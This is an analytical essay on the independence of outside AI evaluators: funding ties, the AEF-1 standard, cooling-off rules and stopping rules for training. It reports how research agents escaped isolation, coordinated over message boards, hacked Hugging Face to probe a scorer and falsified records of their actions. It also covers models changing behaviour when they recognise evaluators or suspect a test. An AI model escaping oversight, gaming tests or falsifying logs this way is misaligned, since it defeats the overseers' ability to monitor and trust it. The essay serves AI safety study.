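Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more honestly under the new one, so better hiring alone does not explain the improvement.

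Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 28%, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. The auditors could not close a plant, but the regulator could. It tended to reserve its severe penalties for extreme violations, so accurate reports posed the greatest risk to the dirtiest plants.

The trial cannshow which change produced the results, because every plant in the new system got all the changes. The accuracy bonus began a year after the others, so its separate effect can be roughly estimated. But no group had random assignment without repeated measurements, or a central pool without random assignment. A government that copied only the central pool might see a much smaller effect than the one in the trial.

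Checking a measurement by repeating it would also be harder for AI than for chimney emissions, where a second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney and find out whether the first one lied. An AI evaluator can rerun a test on the same checkpoint only if somebody has kept it, and even then two honest teams may disagree about what the result means, as METR's two very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest. Rewarding evaluators for agreeing would then encourage them to make the same mistakes.

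### Sponsors and disclosure

Funding can also affect research in which nobody falsifies anything. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), a review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for the medical-evidence network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that had compared drug and device studies by who paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely than independent ones to report that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of independent studies reported that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would.

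The sponsored studies were no worse on most standard measures of quality, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. The bias may come from earlier choices, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one, or from leaving bad results unpublished. Manufacturers may also be good at choosing products that work, so the review does not prove that sponsorship caused the whole difference. For AI, the review suggests that an evaluator's independence depends partly on who chooses the tests, because a company could pay an honest team to run a well-designed test that the company already expects to pass.

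The usual response to a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers estimated the value of the coins in a jar, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar up close gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. The experimenters told the volunteers about the incentive for half of the second group.

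Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 if nobody disclosed the conflict and about $24 if the experimenters did. Volunteers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough. Their average estimate was about $18, compared with about $17 without disclosure, so disclosure left them worse off. The advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the expected discount or because they felt that fair warning gave them permission.

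Experiments with jars of coins differ greatly from AI evaluation, where scientists have reputations to protect and other experts can check their work. In a later study, *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict of interest were more likely to avoid it if they would have to disclose it. Disclosure therefore seems most useful before an evaluator has accepted shares or a consulting contract. It helps much less when a reader has only one report and can't tell how far to discount it.

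### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

Conflicts of interest are most dangerous when a scientist has to approve her own employer's product. The FAA lets aircraft manufacturers appoint some of their own engineers to act on its behalf. At Boeing, these engineers could determine that a design met the safety rules, but Boeing paid them and decided their promotions. The FAA relied on them partly because it lacked staff. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

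Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights that crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

The House transportation committee's final report on the Boeing 737 MAX (2020) describes a simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. The pilot considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Several engineers who represented the FAA inside Boeing knew about the session, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39%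 of the representatives who replied had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

These engineers worked on a project rushed to match a competitor, alongside colleagues they would see again on the next aircraft. Those conditions could have influenced their judgment without any bribery. Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the individuals who act on the agency's behalf and forbidding companies to interfere with them, but it kept the system of delegation.

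An AI law could repeat Boeing's arrangement if it let a company's own risk staff certify its releases. A private verifier would be more independent than Boeing's engineers were, but she would face some of the same pressure if the company chose and paid her and the government had too few experts to check her work. The company would also find her harder to ignore than an adviser, so it would care a great deal about whom it chose.

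### How AI evaluators earn their living

The two best-known evaluators have chosen opposite approaches to funding. METR relies mostly on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free tokens, the units of text that the companies charge customers to process. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. Its supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

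Apollo Research charges the companies it evaluates. Its 2025 document *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* argues that evaluators should earn a fair market price, as they do in established industries, at least until a better mechanism exists. Apollo refuses fees that depend on its findings, takes no grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation. These rules prevent a company from paying for one favourable report, but Apollo still knows that a dissatisfied customer might not hire it again.

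METR avoids that problem but has its own critics. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, pointed out that these companies mainly sell tokens, and that METR's free supply could be worth millions of dollars. Testing a company's model requires running it, so the tokens used for that are hardly a gift. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, and a company could stop providing them.

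Donations create a longer chain of influence. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is the largest source of grants for nonprofit work on AI safety, and its main funders have invested in Anthropic. According to Gyges, METR grew out of an organization that Coefficient had funded, and has since received $10 million from a Coefficient-funded programme at the research organization RAND. Gyges suspected that Coefficient had meant the money for METR, but admitted that this was impossible to prove. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

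Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, has a more direct financial link to AI companies. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient, and that the next wave of such funding depends on AI companies going public. A harsh enough report on one of those companies could, in principle, reduce the funding for future reports.

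It is hard to know how much this matters. A donor may own shares in Anthropic and still want to know whether its models are dangerous, and these donors have paid for much work that embarrassed AI companies. But they have never had to choose between an evaluator's independence and a large part of the money they have to give. The stakes were high when METR reviewed Anthropic's research pace. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, noted that Anthropic had invited METR in as it prepared for what could be the biggest share offering ever, and the findings came out the same month.

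### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have tried to define what independence requires. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. The company must not have organizational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts, including shares that competitors hold in the organization, and whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the company or its direct competitors. METR's staff helped write the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), and METR is one of the main organizations it applies to.

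On 28 November 2026 the computational social scientist Bak-Coleman (2026) attacked the forum's claim to independence in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. He traced the links among AI companies, charities and the forum's 12 member organizations. He found that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, those charities fund evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. He cited the chief executive of Guidelight, a forum member, who had worked for OpenAI and for a charity that funds AI safety. He asked readers to imagine the same arrangement with BP and Shell as the companies and a group called "Cleaner Futures" as the evaluator.

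People involved in the forum pointed him to AEF-1, and he responded on 3 December with a second critique, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which found the standard full of loopholes. Its question about employment covers only people who work for both sides at the same time, leaving out those who have just left the company, recently finished consulting for it or are waiting for a job offer. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks its authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

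His most awkward example comes from METR's review of Anthropic, in which one evaluator had been discussing a job with the company. The checklist correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Readers could learn of the discussions only because METR disclosed them elsewhere in its report, which the question did not require. Another METR researcher had left OpenAI before working on a report that covered the company, and the report's checklist does not mention this.

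Bak-Coleman also objected that AEF-1 does not forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still has it. But it is at least worth having a rule about companies investing in scientists who can see a rival's models during training.

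American heart doctors have a conflict-of-interest rule that might suit AI. A member of a panel that writes treatment guidelines may discuss a drug despite ties to a competing manufacturer, but may not vote on recommendations that involve the drug. This lets the panel use the member's knowledge without giving the member power over the decision. An AI regulator could similarly take advice from a researcher who recently left OpenAI without letting her decide whether OpenAI may release a model.

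Other gaps may be impossible to close with a checklist. No specific question in AEF-1 would reveal that an evaluator had given his shares to his sister, or that he feared losing access after a critical report. Donors can also have stakes in AI companies that the evaluator never discloses. Bak-Coleman thinks established fields have better rules, and those of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors take up about a page, compared with 19 for AEF-1. But the medical rules he prefers also rely heavily on disclosure, and the coin experiment gives some reason to doubt that readers can use disclosures well.

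### METR's answer

METR has acknowledged, in a statement quoted by Gyges, that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it was working from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosted company staff. It commits to removing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest. Under its policy, staff should imagine publishing every detail of a conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less.

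Bak-Coleman applied METR's test to METR itself, and he thinks a reasonable outsider who saw the whole network of donors and former colleagues would lose trust. The test covers the staff who work on a particular assessment. METR can use it to identify an evaluator with a job offer, but a conflict shared by nearly everyone in the field would give METR no reason to replace one person with another.

METR's better defence may be its record. An evaluator that had come to serve the company it oversees would probably not have publicized Anthropic's redactions or released such awkward findings just before the share offering. But outsiders can see only what METR published, so they can't tell whether its staff softened any findings in discussion. The staff might not know either, because people are often unaware of their own bias.

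### Effective altruism and the small pool of experts

Many of these ties involve effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Its donors began paying for research on AI catastrophes more than a decade ago, when few others would. Critics consider this unhealthy because the same donors have supported the people who warned of the danger, the people who test for it and some of those who propose the laws.

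The complaint covers two biases that are easy to confuse, leniency and exaggeration. Gyges mainly fears leniency, because METR's staff would be judging their friends. Exaggeration could come from shared belief. Bak-Coleman dismisses claims that AI is poised to destroy humanity as "crank", and someone who agrees with him will worry that evaluators who take the claim seriously go looking for evidence of it. Leniency would make a veto useless, while exaggeration would lead evaluators to veto safe systems. The same scientist could have both biases if she is too ready to believe that AI in general is dangerous and too ready to trust the company where her friends work.

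Defenders of the evaluators reply that the pool of experts is small. Someone who can tell whether a frontier model is concealing its abilities has probably worked at an AI company or learned the job at a nonprofit that these donors funded. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI. Excluding everyone with such a background would leave evaluation to people who know much less than the companies do, and it would lose the former employees who know which questions a company would rather not answer.

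This is a good reason to put up with some conflicts for now. But the conflicts can still do harm, and the reason gets weaker every year that nobody trains other people. Universities, governments, and the accounting and security firms that already audit other technologies could all do this training. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues for combining the skills of technical evaluators with those of assurance professionals, who know how to examine a company's controls and records. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits, and would benefit if AI companies had to hire firms like it. Her point about skills is still reasonable, though her profession also has a history of trouble over being paid by the companies it audits.

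### Friends inside the company

Scientists embedded in a company may become friends with its staff. METR's evaluators at Anthropic will eat with the people whose work they judge and will probably come to like many of them. Embedding is partly meant to encourage this, since an engineer is more likely to mention a problem to someone she knows.

Gyges compares this unfavourably with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to withdraw. Gyges also rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, because those supervisors work for the government.

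But government supervisors can grow close to banks too. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervision had failed. The staff he interviewed in 2009 described a culture of deference to the banks, and one of them said that capture set in within three weeks on the job. The banks did not choose or pay these supervisors, so changing who pays will not do much to prevent deference that comes from friendship or a wish to avoid arguments.

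Rotation helps more, and the NRC moves its resident inspectors for this reason. But the NRC can replace one trained inspector with another who has used the same rulebook, whereas an AI evaluator may need months to learn a company's systems. By then a short posting would be nearly over. A compromise would be to keep the embedded team for a year or two and have someone who has never worked in the building review its draft conclusions.

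### Ways to reduce the conflicts

Desai points out that the White House Accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out or what independence requires. A firm could help design a company's safeguards and then be paid to approve them. In Europe, the AI Office has begun to work on a definition for evaluators of general-purpose models under the EU's code of practice. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on independence and qualifications, planned for July.

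#### Pooling the money

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For the largest companies, this would be about $10 million to $50 million, similar to what big American corporations pay their auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and evaluators would have to stop evaluating a company after a set period.

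No single company could then punish an evaluator by withholding her fee. The companies might still share an interest in lenient evaluations, and Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, start the fund. Much would depend on who sat on the nonprofit's board. A levy set by law would be safer than voluntary contributions, because companies could not threaten to stop contributing after a bad year.

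#### Assigning the evaluators

A clearinghouse would go further by taking the choice of evaluator away from the company. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in and assign auditors neutrally. This is the closest proposal to the Gujarat system. Its weakness is that joining is voluntary, and the companies with the most to hide have the least reason to join unless customers or insurers require it.

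Assignment also works better with many auditors. If only three organizations can test for scheming, the company will soon know how strict each one is, and each will know it is likely to be assigned to that company again. The clearinghouse could still prevent the company from dropping the strictest one.

Companies may resist losing the power to choose their scientists, as Wall Street resisted losing its choice of credit-rating agencies. The agencies had given top ratings to bad mortgage investments while being paid by the banks that sold them. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign the agencies, but the final law only ordered a study, so banks could still choose who rated their investments.

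#### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off rule makes an evaluator wait before joining a company she has judged, or makes a company's former employee wait before judging it. Evidence from finance supports making evaluators wait. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found that credit analysts gave inflated ratings to the companies that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later left for private law firms had, on average, pursued tougher enforcement, perhaps to show off their skills.

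The difference may be that the analysts joined a company they had judged, while the lawyers were mostly advertising themselves to a whole profession. That favours a narrow rule, under which an evaluator could not negotiate a job with the company she is assessing or join it for a year afterwards, but could work elsewhere. A ban on joining any AI company would protect her judgement a little more but make evaluators much harder to recruit. Because the field has only a handful of employers, even the narrow rule would be a real sacrifice, so evaluators who accept it should probably earn more.

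#### Banning equity

A ban on owning shares is simpler, and people on both sides already support it. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Koivula and Tlaie mention the practical difficulty that former employees of private companies often cannot sell their shares for some time. That difficulty eases once a company's shares trade publicly and any restrictions on selling have expired.

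A ban on shareholdings would need to cover spouses and close relatives, as well as shares in rivals. It could not sensibly cover every pension fund, since AI companies make up so much of the stock market that almost any saver has some interest in their success. It also would not cover donors. An evaluator could publish which of its large donors hold substantial stakes in AI companies and refuse to take more than, say, a tenth of its budget from any one of them, though few evaluators could afford that limit today.

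#### Using rival evaluators

The Evaluator Forum's letter asked for several organizations at each company. If two teams each have a 30% chance of missing a problem and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is 9%. Teams with the same training, donors and friends will tend to miss the same problems, so that chance could be close to 30%, and the second team would then add little.

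Competitors are one source of reviewers with a different perspective. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. A rival's scientists can find faults and have no wish to hide them, but they may exaggerate, and no company will let a competitor read its training records. Scientists from a rival are therefore better suited to testing a released model than to working inside the company.

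Insurers have a different interest, because they lose money if they underestimate a danger and customers if they exaggerate it. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could offer lower premiums to companies that pass a credible assessment, but a disaster that harmed everyone at once might exceed what any insurer could pay. For those risks, the second team would probably have to come from a government or a university.

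Having more evaluators also doesn't make up for asking them the wrong question. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poor assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. An employer there could hire a fully independent auditor and still learn little about whether its software treated applicants fairly.

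## Whether outside scientists can know enough in time

An evaluator with no conflicts of interest can still misjudge a model, or judge it correctly too late. Some people therefore want outside scientists to remain advisers until their methods improve. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives this view some support. It reports little stable scientific consensus in the field and attributes this to the pace of technological change. Other people think the same pace makes waiting dangerous, because the methods may never catch up and companies would keep every decision in the meantime.

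Those who argue for waiting overlook how little the companies themselves know. When nobody can measure a danger well, company executives can't either, but they still have to decide whether to continue. Poor science is a reason for caution whoever decides. It is a reason to leave the decision with the company only if its staff know much more than outsiders, and in July 2026 OpenAI's staff went at least a week without realising what their own agents were doing.

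### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026 OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. It meant to keep most of the agents running on them isolated from one another and off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent left a note for others on 12 May, and an agent had reached the internet by 26 May. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour later that month, but the leaders who dealt with a security incident on 5 July did not know that the agents had built a message board. They closed some of the gaps, and the company resumed testing.

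One test consisted of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat. By 8 July they had a new message board, and over the next few days hundreds of them worked together to break into Hugging Face. Judging by their recorded reasoning, they did this mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to catch them cheating. They were wrong about the scorer, so the attack did not raise their scores.

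Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its own data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its agents were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

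A test before release would probably have missed all this, since OpenAI never planned to release the main model. The behaviour had grown during training and depended on conditions that a small test leaves out, such as tens of thousands of agents starting at once and some of them running for days. The agents also ran without the protections that customers' models have. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure on these tasks could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

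About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the released model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research had tested Sol and, in an assessment dated 9 July, reported no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. That conclusion may still be right, because it only compared Sol with other models on one kind of risk. But few readers would have guessed from it that copies of Sol would soon help attack another company.

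OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning but had not switched them on for these tests, so a lack of science was not its main problem. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI has improved its monitors with hindsight. Staff had seen the warning signs six weeks before the attack, and an outsider with a right to inspect might at least have asked why nobody was monitoring the tests.

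### What outside investigators could establish

METR and Redwood Research agreed on 29 July to answer seven questions about the incident, and published their findings four weeks later. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain that they had planned to spend only two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice because the data had gaps. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and ended with about 1,300. Each return visit substantially changed their understanding, so a report written after the first two days would have been much less reliable.

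The investigators established that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds and took part anyway. At least a fifth showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified records. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer. The falsifications they found were small and obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

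Wijk and colleagues had about $400,000 worth of free access and left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

The agreement with OpenAI also left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern and whether the company's fixes would work. A scientist would need to answer those questions before allowing training to resume. Three capable people could work out within a month what had happened, but nobody had asked them to judge what was likely to happen next.

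### Models that recognise the person asking

Evaluators also need to know whether a model treats them like anyone else. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, investigated this for Transluce in August 2026. They created 280 user identities in four groups of 70:

- well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers
- invented people with the same employers
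- celebrities from outside AI
- ordinary Americans, as a baseline

The researchers showed the model an email address and a brief note of the person's name and background, much as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, might. For every identity, they gave the model the same four kinds of task: predicting its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimating its chance of solving hard problems, grading answers and responding to borderline harmful requests.

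When the user appeared to be a well-known person in AI, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve the problems. It also graded answers 0.11 points lower out of ten. These differences are too consistent to be chance, and some individuals produced much larger ones. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. With Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising claims about AI, it was 14 points more likely to treat such requests as suspicious. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but eight of the ten with the largest overall effects.

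The researchers repeated part of the experiment on 24 models from six families, comparing Askell with ordinary users. Her name lowered the confidence of 22 models, and the drop was statistically clear in 16. In 30% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5, one of the older models, wrote in its reasoning that it recognised the user. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in fewer than 3%, although their behaviour still changed. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%.

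A shift of a point or two would rarely change a decision about a model that misbehaves in a third of tests, but it could matter if the result were close to an agreed limit. The study did not measure sabotage or deception, the behaviour a veto would depend on, so the size of the effect there is unknown. More tests under the same name wouldn't help, because each would have the same bias. An evaluator would do better to repeat the test under several identities, including those of some ordinary employees, and publish the range of results.

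A larger problem is that a model may suspect it is being tested. When Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra over three days, the model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In 41% to 51% of samples, Astra's output also mentioned that it might be in a test, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

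Chiodo, the Cambridge auditor, told Krywko that evaluators need to sample a model when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Steinhardt replied that sampling ordinary use won't reveal new problems before they occur. Google researchers Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026) tried to address both concerns in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* by placing opportunities to misbehave inside coding tasks in Google's real research software. Gemini models rarely identified the tasks as tests and did not scheme unprompted, but they sometimes schemed when the instructions encouraged them to act more independently or gave them a hidden goal. An outsider could hardly build such a test without access to a company's code.

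### How access changes the errors

An evaluator can miss a real danger (a false negative) or report one that doesn't exist (a false positive). She will make more of both errors if she has little time and shallow access.

If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 sessions, an evaluator who has time for only 200 sessions has an 82% chance of never seeing it. Even with 1,000 sessions, the chance is 37%. If the company shows her the probabilities the model gives to its possible next words, she can sometimes estimate how likely a rare response is without waiting for it to appear.

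*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the term grey-box access for a level between black-box access, in which evaluators see only a model's outputs, and white-box access, in which they can examine everything inside it and retrain it. Retraining can bring out abilities that a model does not show when simply asked. Apollo Research (2026) wants white-box access because a deceptive model that recognises tests could behave well in all of them.

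Access also reduces false positives. With more time, an evaluator can repeat a surprising result and check whether her own software caused it. More information would show her which safeguards customers will get. If she tests a model without them, she may report a danger that the product doesn't have, and OpenAI's hundredfold difference suggests how large that mistake could be. The same information would stop her from assuming that the public product's safeguards also cover the company's internal work.

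Most evaluators have had much less than this. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* names Apollo, METR and CAISI as testers that lack the time and model access for rigorous work. Restricted access may account for some of the weakness in outside evaluations, so that weakness alone is not a good reason to keep evaluators out.

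### Five looks at the same data

An evaluator who follows a model through training will test it repeatedly, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. Medical statisticians have dealt with this problem for decades.

If a drug does nothing, researchers who analyse its trial results once, with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it works. If they analyse the results five times as the data accumulate, and would stop at the first positive result, the chance rises to 14.2%. With 100 analyses it is 37.4%. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* takes these figures from a 1969 paper by Peter Armitage and colleagues. Five separate trials would give at least one false alarm about 23% of the time. The figure for five analyses of one trial is lower because each analysis includes all the earlier patients, so the results tend to agree.

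Researchers who test a trial's data repeatedly can limit false alarms by demanding stronger evidence at each look. Klim McPherson calculated in 1974 that ten looks at the 5% significance level raise the overall false-alarm rate to nearly 20%, and that using a 1.07% level at each look brings it back to 5%. He also wanted researchers to fix the number and timing of looks in the trial's protocol, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

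*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) compares three common ways of setting thresholds for five evenly spaced looks at the data, each of which keeps the overall false-positive rate at roughly 5%.

| Method | Threshold at the first four looks | Threshold at the last look |
|---|---|---|
| Pocock | About 1.6% | About 1.6% |
| Peto | 0.1% | 5% |
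| O'Brien-Fleming | Extremely strict at first, then gradually easier | About 4% |

In a Brazilian trial of a procedure for removing blood clots after a stroke, for example, the researchers set a threshold of 1.25% for their first look at the results, after a quarter of the planned 690 patients. The result was 0.4%, and they stopped recruiting on the advice of the trial's monitoring committee. Because they had written the threshold down beforehand, they could not easily have adjusted it to suit the result.

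### A stopping rule for training

A company and an outside scientist could agree on similar rules before a training run begins. They would need to settle at least these points:

1. What the scientist will measure, and how she will score ambiguous cases.
2. When she will look. She might test after every fifth of the planned computing. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, has also suggested testing whenever a model exceeds the previous best on general benchmarks, or after a significant change to the system.
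3. What result at each look counts as an alarm, and how many false alarms both sides will tolerate over the whole run.
4. How long an alarm stops training, who can restart it and on what evidence.
5. What happens if the company changes the training in response.
6. How she will report every look, including those that found nothing. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guideline for reporting randomised trials, already asks researchers to explain their interim analyses and stopping rules.

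Ciolino and colleagues advise monitoring committees to treat thresholds as guidelines, because a committee may know something the statistic leaves out. For AI, an alarm could automatically trigger a short pause, so that training would not continue while people argued. The scientist could then judge what to do next.

The comparison with medicine fails because the model changes between tests. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, so researchers can pool all their results. Five checkpoints are in effect five different models, and testing the second reveals only a little about the fifth. An evaluator who applies a 5% threshold to each can therefore expect a false alarm in up to 23% of sound runs, rather than the 14% she would expect if she could pool the results. To bring this down to 5%, she would need a threshold of about 1% at each checkpoint.

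A stricter threshold makes it easier to miss real problems. Suppose ten out of 100 training runs contain a real problem that is visible at only one of five checkpoints, and a test with a 5% threshold catches it 80% of the time. The evaluator would find about eight of the ten, but she would also raise false alarms in about 20 of the 90 sound runs. With a 1% threshold, she would raise only four or five false alarms but find only five or six of the real problems. She could get back to eight by running about 60% more tests at each checkpoint. This is easier in AI than in medicine, because more tests mostly require computing time, while a clinical trial would have to recruit more patients.

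Strict early thresholds also make less sense for AI. Clinical trials use them because early results come from few patients and fluctuate, but an AI evaluator can run as many tests on the first checkpoint as on the last. The evaluator may even want a looser threshold early on, if Apollo is right that a bad tendency may be visible before further training hides it.

In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it. Apollo later found that the released version schemed about half as often as the checkpoint when given no particular goal, but about as often when its instructions pushed it strongly towards one. Apollo was still unsure whether its advice had been too cautious. If the advice had been a veto, somebody would have had to decide whether it still applied to the changed model.

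A company that adjusts training until a test no longer detects a problem may have removed only the problem's visible signs. Correcting for repeated testing does not solve this. The evaluator would need a record of what the company changed, which Apollo Research calls a process review, and a new test that the company had not seen.

### People who can use the access

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) appeared less than two weeks after Amodei and Altman promised to let evaluators in. Evaluators with access may still not learn enough. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can get as little done as one with none, and that auditors primarily need access to people. The Hugging Face investigators had more than a million message-board entries, and their AI assistants wrote over a thousand pages of analysis that often missed the most important findings.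 The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had compiled the data.

Few people can do this work. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. The Frontier Model Forum says the supply of outside assessors is still "relatively nascent". Money and computing are scarce too. Most university groups could not spend $400,000 on six days of analysis, and the investigators managed it only because OpenAI gave them the credits.

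The shortage is worse outside a few rich countries. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes. In a 2025 exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran the models themselves. Evaluators who designed tests without controlling the computing, funding and model access they relied on were at most partly independent.

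A shortage of people also limits how fast outsiders can act. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. To keep one person on call for this at all hours, an outside institute would need at least five people for each company. Outsiders would do better to check that the company has such a rule and follows it. After a pause, they could decide whether the activity may resume, since that decision takes days or weeks and is less urgent.

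Waiting for more experts before granting any access would prolong the shortage. Apollo Research describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem, since companies hesitate to open their training runs to inexperienced people, and people cannot get experience without seeing training runs. It suggests starting with old runs, or with the training data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. Leaks from an old run would do the company less harm, and evaluators could learn the methods before anyone relied on their verdict.

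### Evidence for three different decisions

How strong a scientist's evidence must be depends on how she plans to use it. Publishing a concern requires the least. One well-documented observation can be enough if she explains how many tests she ran to find it, what access she had and what else might account for it. Other teams can then try to repeat the observation, and readers can discount it if those teams fail.

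To order a short pause, an outside scientist should have either a clear breach of a rule or a result beyond a threshold agreed in advance. A breach needs no statistics, only confirmation that it happened. When OpenAI's staff saw an agent on the internet where the company had forbidden it, that would have justified stopping for a few days in late May, about six weeks before the attack. A change in how often a model deceives its graders does need a statistical threshold, but a fairly lenient one may be enough. If a pause causes little disruption, ordering one requires less evidence, and a false alarm in one of every five runs might be tolerable. She should also be able to name a question that the pause could settle, because without one she would have no good reason to begin the pause or to end it.

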